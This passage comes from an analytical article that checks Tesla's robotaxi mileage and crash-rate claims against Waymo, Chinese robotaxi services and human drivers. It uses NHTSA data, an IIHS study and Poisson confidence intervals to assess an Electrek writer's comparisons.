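One week's growth cannot settle that. Tesla could raise its driverless mileage quickly by removing monitors from cars that were already giving rides and by putting registered but idle cars to work, but it can do each only once per car. The same percentage growth also becomes harder as the fleet gets bigger. In Austin, 30% growth meant about 100,000 more miles, roughly what 90 busy cars drive in a week. At Waymo's scale, it would mean finding work for more than 1,000 additional cars in a single week. If Tesla kept growing by 30% a week for a year, its taxis would be driving about 470 billion miles a week, several times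 as much as everyone in the United States drives now.

A longer period is more informative. Tesla's driverless mileage grew by about 20% a week over the roughly nine weeks from its August average to mid-October 2026. In December 2025 Lambert had said there was "simply no evidence" that Tesla's cheaper system would let it scale faster. The later growth is some evidence that it would, but not much, because it covers only nine weeks and started from a small base.

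### The 10 million miles

On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari noted that Tesla did not say whether the total included supervised rides or testing before paid rides began.

Tesla's earlier figures can be used to check the claim. The 3.1 million miles in its October safety report are consistent with a driverless total, because they match the nearly 2 million at the end of September plus two and a half weeks at the new pace. To reach 10 million driverless miles by 2 December, Tesla would have had to add 6.9 million in a little over six weeks. That is an average of almost 1.1 million a week, about twice its best week up to then. Weekly mileage would have had to grow by around 18% every week.

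This is possible, since Robotaxi Tracker listed more than 1,300 Teslas by then, and they could drive about 1.4 million miles a week if they were as busy as Waymo's cars. But if the 10 million also includes the roughly 2 million supervised paid miles that Tesla had recorded by June, the growth needed falls to about 8% a week, and less if later Bay Area rides count too.

If Waymo did not grow after mid-October, Tesla would close a sevenfold gap in about 12 weeks at 18% weekly growth, or about 25 weeks at 8%. Tesla could show which reading is right by publishing its driverless total separately.

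### The other driverless services

In June 2026, Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* reported on an index from Autnmy AI, a research and advisory firm. The index ranked Waymo first, followed by the Chinese services Apollo Go (owned by the search company Baidu), Pony.ai and WeRide. Tesla came fifth. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was also well behind the Chinese services.

Autnmy AI scores companies on six factors and gives 70% of the weight to autonomous operations, scale and revenue. The other three are commercial partnerships, manufacturing and openness about safety. Pilots that still use safety drivers add little to a company's score, so the index resembles Lambert's test. The Chinese companies scored well because they were expanding abroad, deploying paid services with Uber, Lyft, Bolt and Grab in Europe, Asia and the Middle East.

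The ranking is hard to check because its algorithm is proprietary, and it depends on the accuracy of the companies' public disclosures. Even simple figures can be misreported. Axios first gave Waymo 250,000 weekly rides and 1,500 vehicles, then corrected the figures to more than 500,000 and 3,500. The ranking is also out of date for Tesla, which had 69 registered robotaxis in Texas at the time.

Lists of cities where a driverless service is active can include cities where it is only testing. Zoox's vehicle, like the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. S&P Global (2025) described Zoox's fleet as active in eight cities, including Atlanta, but that included testing. Nearly a year later, in November 2026, EVwire reported that Zoox was starting rides in Atlanta, and only for employees.

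Lambert has written little about these companies in his comparisons. His articles on the "rookie numbers", the shrinking fleet and the "false summit" compare Tesla only with Waymo. Baidu appears in the first article only in a reader's comment. A reader who relied on those articles could easily have thought Tesla was Waymo's closest rival in June 2026, when three Chinese companies ranked between them in the index.

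## Crash rates per mile

Lambert also compares how often the cars crash, since a large driverless fleet could still be dangerous. He divides each company's mileage by the number of crashes it has reported to NHTSA.

### What companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires a report if an automated driving system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash. At first, companies with driverless cars had to report almost any crash that caused injury or property damage, and the most serious ones within a day. NHTSA relaxed the order on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They report lesser crashes monthly, and only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. For driver-assistance systems such as FSD (Supervised), companies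 have to report only serious crashes.

Tesla launched its taxi service six days after the change, so all of its Robotaxi reports fall under the looser rules, while most of Waymo's fall under the stricter ones. This makes Waymo look worse in a simple count. NHTSA also doesn't require companies to disclose their cars' mileage, so Lambert has to find it elsewhere.

### Lambert's three calculations

Lambert published his first comparison in Electrek in late October 2025. Tesla had reported four crashes and had just told investors that its Austin taxis had driven 250,000 miles. Waymo had 1,267 crashes in the database and more than 125 million driverless miles. Lambert concluded that Waymo's rate was "much lower" and that the true difference could be ten times larger because Tesla's monitors were preventing an unknown number of crashes.

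Lambert's first calculation understated Tesla's crash rate because it counted only four crashes. His list from the following January shows seven between July and September, including three that had not yet appeared in the database in October. Seven crashes in 250,000 miles is one per 36,000 miles.

The January list appeared in Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*. Lambert counted nine crashes through November and took a figure of about 500,000 miles from a chart in Tesla's earnings report. The headline gives Tesla's crash rate as three times that of humans, but the text puts it at nine times because it uses a different human baseline. The text assumes one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, while the headline assumes one crash per 200,000 miles, which includes an estimate of crashes not reported to police. The headline's baseline is better because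 Tesla has to report such crashes too, though it gives a ratio of 3.6.

The same article gives Waymo "over 25 million" miles, three months after Lambert had given 125 million. He probably dropped a digit. The mistake did no harm because he didn't calculate a crash rate from it, but with 1,267 crashes it would have given Waymo one crash per 20,000 miles, a far worse rate than Tesla's.

In February 2026 Lambert counted 14 crashes involving Tesla's taxis in an estimated 800,000 miles. He compared this with Tesla's figure for the average American driver, one minor collision per 229,000 miles. He concluded that the taxis crashed nearly four times as often, which he called a "fundamental performance gap".

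Lambert's February mileage estimate started from about 700,000 paid miles through November, apparently taken from the same chart he had used for his figure of 500,000 in January. If 700,000 is right, the January rate should have been one crash per 78,000 miles. If 500,000 is right and the taxis then drove the extra 100,000 miles he assumed, the February rate should have been one crash per 43,000 miles.

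| Cars | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2025 | 4 | 250,000 | 62,500 | 24,000 to 229,000 |
| Tesla, January 2026 | 9 | 500,000 | 55,000 | 29,000 to 121,000 |
| Tesla, February 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Waymo, October 2025 | 1,267 | 125 million | 98,600 | 93,000 to 104,000 |

### How much a few crashes can show

The last column shows how much chance alone could have changed each result. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* crashes is e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!, where *λ* is the expected number.

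If Tesla's taxis had four crashes in 250,000 miles, the 95% confidence interval for their crash rate is one per 24,000 to 229,000 miles. The ends of that range correspond to an expected 10.24 crashes, which would produce four or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and an expected 1.09, which would produce four or more only 2.5% of the time. The same method gives one crash per 34,000 to 105,000 miles for the 14 crashes in February.

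Both ranges include Waymo's raw rate. At that rate, Tesla's taxis would have had about eight crashes in 800,000 miles instead of 14, which suggests that Tesla's rate is higher but doesn't prove it. When Lambert wrote in October that Tesla was clearly "way behind Waymo" in safety, he had data on only four crashes and no statistical basis for the claim.

The comparison with humans is statistically stronger. The February range excludes both 200,000 and 229,000 miles per crash, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. But the calculation treats different kinds of crashes and miles as if they were the same.

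### Different crashes and different miles

Many of the crashes Tesla reported were minor. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, describes the five that brought the total to 14. In two, a Tesla backed into an object, once at 1 mph and once at 2 mph. The others were a collision with a truck at 4 mph, a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla, and a collision with a fixed object at 17 mph. Human drivers rarely report such minor crashes, so human baselines miss most of them.

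Some crashes were also other people's fault. Excluding those from Tesla's total would be fair only if similar crashes were excluded from the human baseline, which also includes drivers hit by someone else. The mix of roads makes FSD (Supervised) look better in Tesla's own comparison, but it makes the taxis look worse because they drove on city streets.

The mileage figures may also not be comparable, because Lambert's February figure covers paid miles, while Waymo's rider-only total includes trips to pick someone up. A study by Awad Abdelhalim of MIT found that Waymo's cars had passengers for only about 56% of their miles by late 2025. Tesla hasn't published its share, but if it were similar, 800,000 paid miles would mean about 1.4 million total miles, or one crash per 102,000 miles. That is slightly better than Waymo's raw rate, so this adjustment alone could remove the difference between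 the companies.

The monitors bias the comparison the other way, in Tesla's favor, and Lambert was right that nobody outside Tesla could say by how much.

David Rosenthal, who writes DSHR's Blog, gives another reason to think Lambert was too easy on Tesla. In *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026), he argues that a taxi service should be compared with taxi drivers, and cites a New York study in which they crashed a third less often than other drivers. That would make Tesla six times worse instead of four times worse. Taxi drivers are a sensible baseline if robotaxis mainly replace taxis, but a ratio from New York may not hold in Austin. The sixfold figure also has every problem of the fourfold figure it is calculated from.

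### The redacted reports

Outsiders could have settled some of this by reading the crash narratives, but until May 2026 Tesla marked every Robotaxi narrative as confidential business information. Lambert complained that Tesla withheld them while Waymo, Zoox and other companies gave full descriptions. He pointed to a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo hit a child, which sounds terrible in a one-line entry. Waymo explained that the child had run out from behind an SUV and that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact.

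Tesla no longer redacts these narratives. Electrek reported that in May Tesla filed new versions of all its older reports, covering 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. EVwire put the average speed in these crashes at 5.9 mph, and in several the Tesla had stopped before another vehicle, a scooter or a pedicab touched it. In a July 2026 article for Electrek, Lambert credited Tesla for the change and wrote that "the crash count alone never told the story". He said he had long suspected that most of the crashes weren't Tesla's fault. That is hard to reconcile with his February claim of a "fundamental performance gap", which he based on the crash count alone.

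Tesla still withholds details about its driver-assistance software. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey for which Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but redacted its data.

### Better evidence on Waymo

A fairer method is to compare crashes of the same severity in the same places. Waymo does this in its safety data, using human crash rates from the cities where it operates and adjusting for where its cars drive. Injury crashes are a better measure than minor collisions because people are much more likely to report them. By September 2025, after 127 million miles, Waymo reported 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. A year later, it reported 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer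 Serious Crashes* (2026).

Those are the company's own claims, but an independent study published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. It compared about 50 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same cities. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

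The researchers started with 736 Waymo crash reports. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, they judged 22% serious enough for police to normally record, and counted 64 that happened while the car was driving itself. Waymo's rate was therefore one counted crash per 780,000 miles, about an eighth of the raw rate in Lambert's comparison.

The human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles is one per 246,000 miles, so Lambert's baseline of one per 500,000 understated human crashes in these cities by about half. If the same 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes had been serious enough for the police, its taxis would have had about three in 800,000 miles, or one per 260,000, which is roughly the human rate. The real share for Tesla may be quite different, and its taxis had safety monitors, but counting minor bumps could largely account for the claim that they crashed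 four times as often as humans.

In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo was still testing there and had driven few miles, so that figure is weak evidence either way. The study therefore offers no good evidence that Waymo was safer than human drivers in Austin, where all of the Tesla crashes in Lambert's calculations happened.

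Rosenthal's objection also applies to Waymo. If taxi drivers crash a third less often than average, Waymo's advantage over them would be about 53% instead of 68%. The study's lead author, Eric Teoh, warned that current data collection "isn't good enough" for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

### Tesla without the monitors

Once Tesla removed its monitors, observers could check how many crashes the monitors had been preventing. Motorhead counted 43 Robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data through September 2026. Of these, 24 involved driverless cars, which had driven nearly 2 million miles. That is about one crash per 83,000 miles, with a 95% range of roughly 56,000 to 130,000 miles.

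The fleet doesn't seem to have depended on its monitors to prevent most of its crashes. The rate is a little better than Lambert's February figure, and Waymo's raw rate falls inside the range. His suggestion that the true gap might be ten times larger now looks wrong. But Tesla had also improved its software by then, and it chose where to remove the monitors first. The mileage may also be more complete than the paid miles in Lambert's earlier calculation.

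Motorhead says crashes surged in August and September, growing faster than mileage. Tesla's mileage milestones suggest otherwise for the driverless cars, which had 18 crashes in about 1 million miles through the end of August, then six in nearly another million in September. Luck alone would rarely produce a difference this large, though late reports could still shrink it, as they did with Lambert's October count.

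Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on 22 October 2026. According to DoNews, Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles. Tesla estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

If four airbag crashes were expected, the chance of having none would be only about 2%. Having none is therefore fairly good evidence that the taxis are safer than an average driver, if Tesla's estimate suits the streets they use. But at the rate for manually driven Teslas, 3.1 million miles would produce about 1.4 major collisions on average, and none about a quarter of the time.

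The claim of zero injuries conflicts with Motorhead's count, which includes a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. Tesla's report runs to 18 October, so its period includes that crash. The difference may come from how injuries are defined, because NHTSA's database records the most serious injury that anyone *alleges*, while Tesla may count only injuries it has confirmed. NHTSA's data come from Tesla's own filings, so Tesla's claim of zero needs an explanation. One injury crash would still be a good result, since Tesla expected nine from human drivers.

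### Cybercabs and remote operators

On 16 November 2026, Electrek reported eight crashes involving the Cybercab in the two months after its launch. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) says that four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved cars with steering wheels and human supervisors, in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. Tesla hasn't given separate mileage for the Cybercab, so nobody can calculate its crash rate per mile.

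Other drivers caused some of the crashes. One driver hit a Cybercab in a parking lot, and another rear-ended one in traffic. A more worrying report describes a Cybercab crossing a sidewalk and dropping off the curb at 3 mph. That speed would cause hardly any damage, but driving across a sidewalk is a serious mistake.

Accounts of the injuries differ. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and a hospital visit. Webtekno reports in *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* that both crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds with a test driver in the car. If Webtekno is right, Tesla could reasonably leave those two crashes out of a report on its driverless taxis, but that wouldn't explain the hospital case in Motorhead's count of driverless crashes.

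*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) identifies five other Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 one operator drove a car up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In August 2026 another touched a parked SUV at 0.4 mph while trying to pass a concrete mixer, and a third hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph.

Tesla's crash reports can't show how often remote takeovers end in a collision, because companies don't file crash reports about takeovers that go well. Lambert emphasized that every remote takeover in those reports ended in a collision, but that is true by definition. Five crashes could come from ten takeovers or from 10,000, and Tesla doesn't publish the number of takeovers.

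Motorhead's comparison is more useful. In four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took control, so the operators were mostly rescuing stuck cars rather than preventing crashes. Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and none describes a remote operator driving. Tesla's crashes therefore show a risk in how it rescues its cars, but they are poor evidence of how well its software drives.
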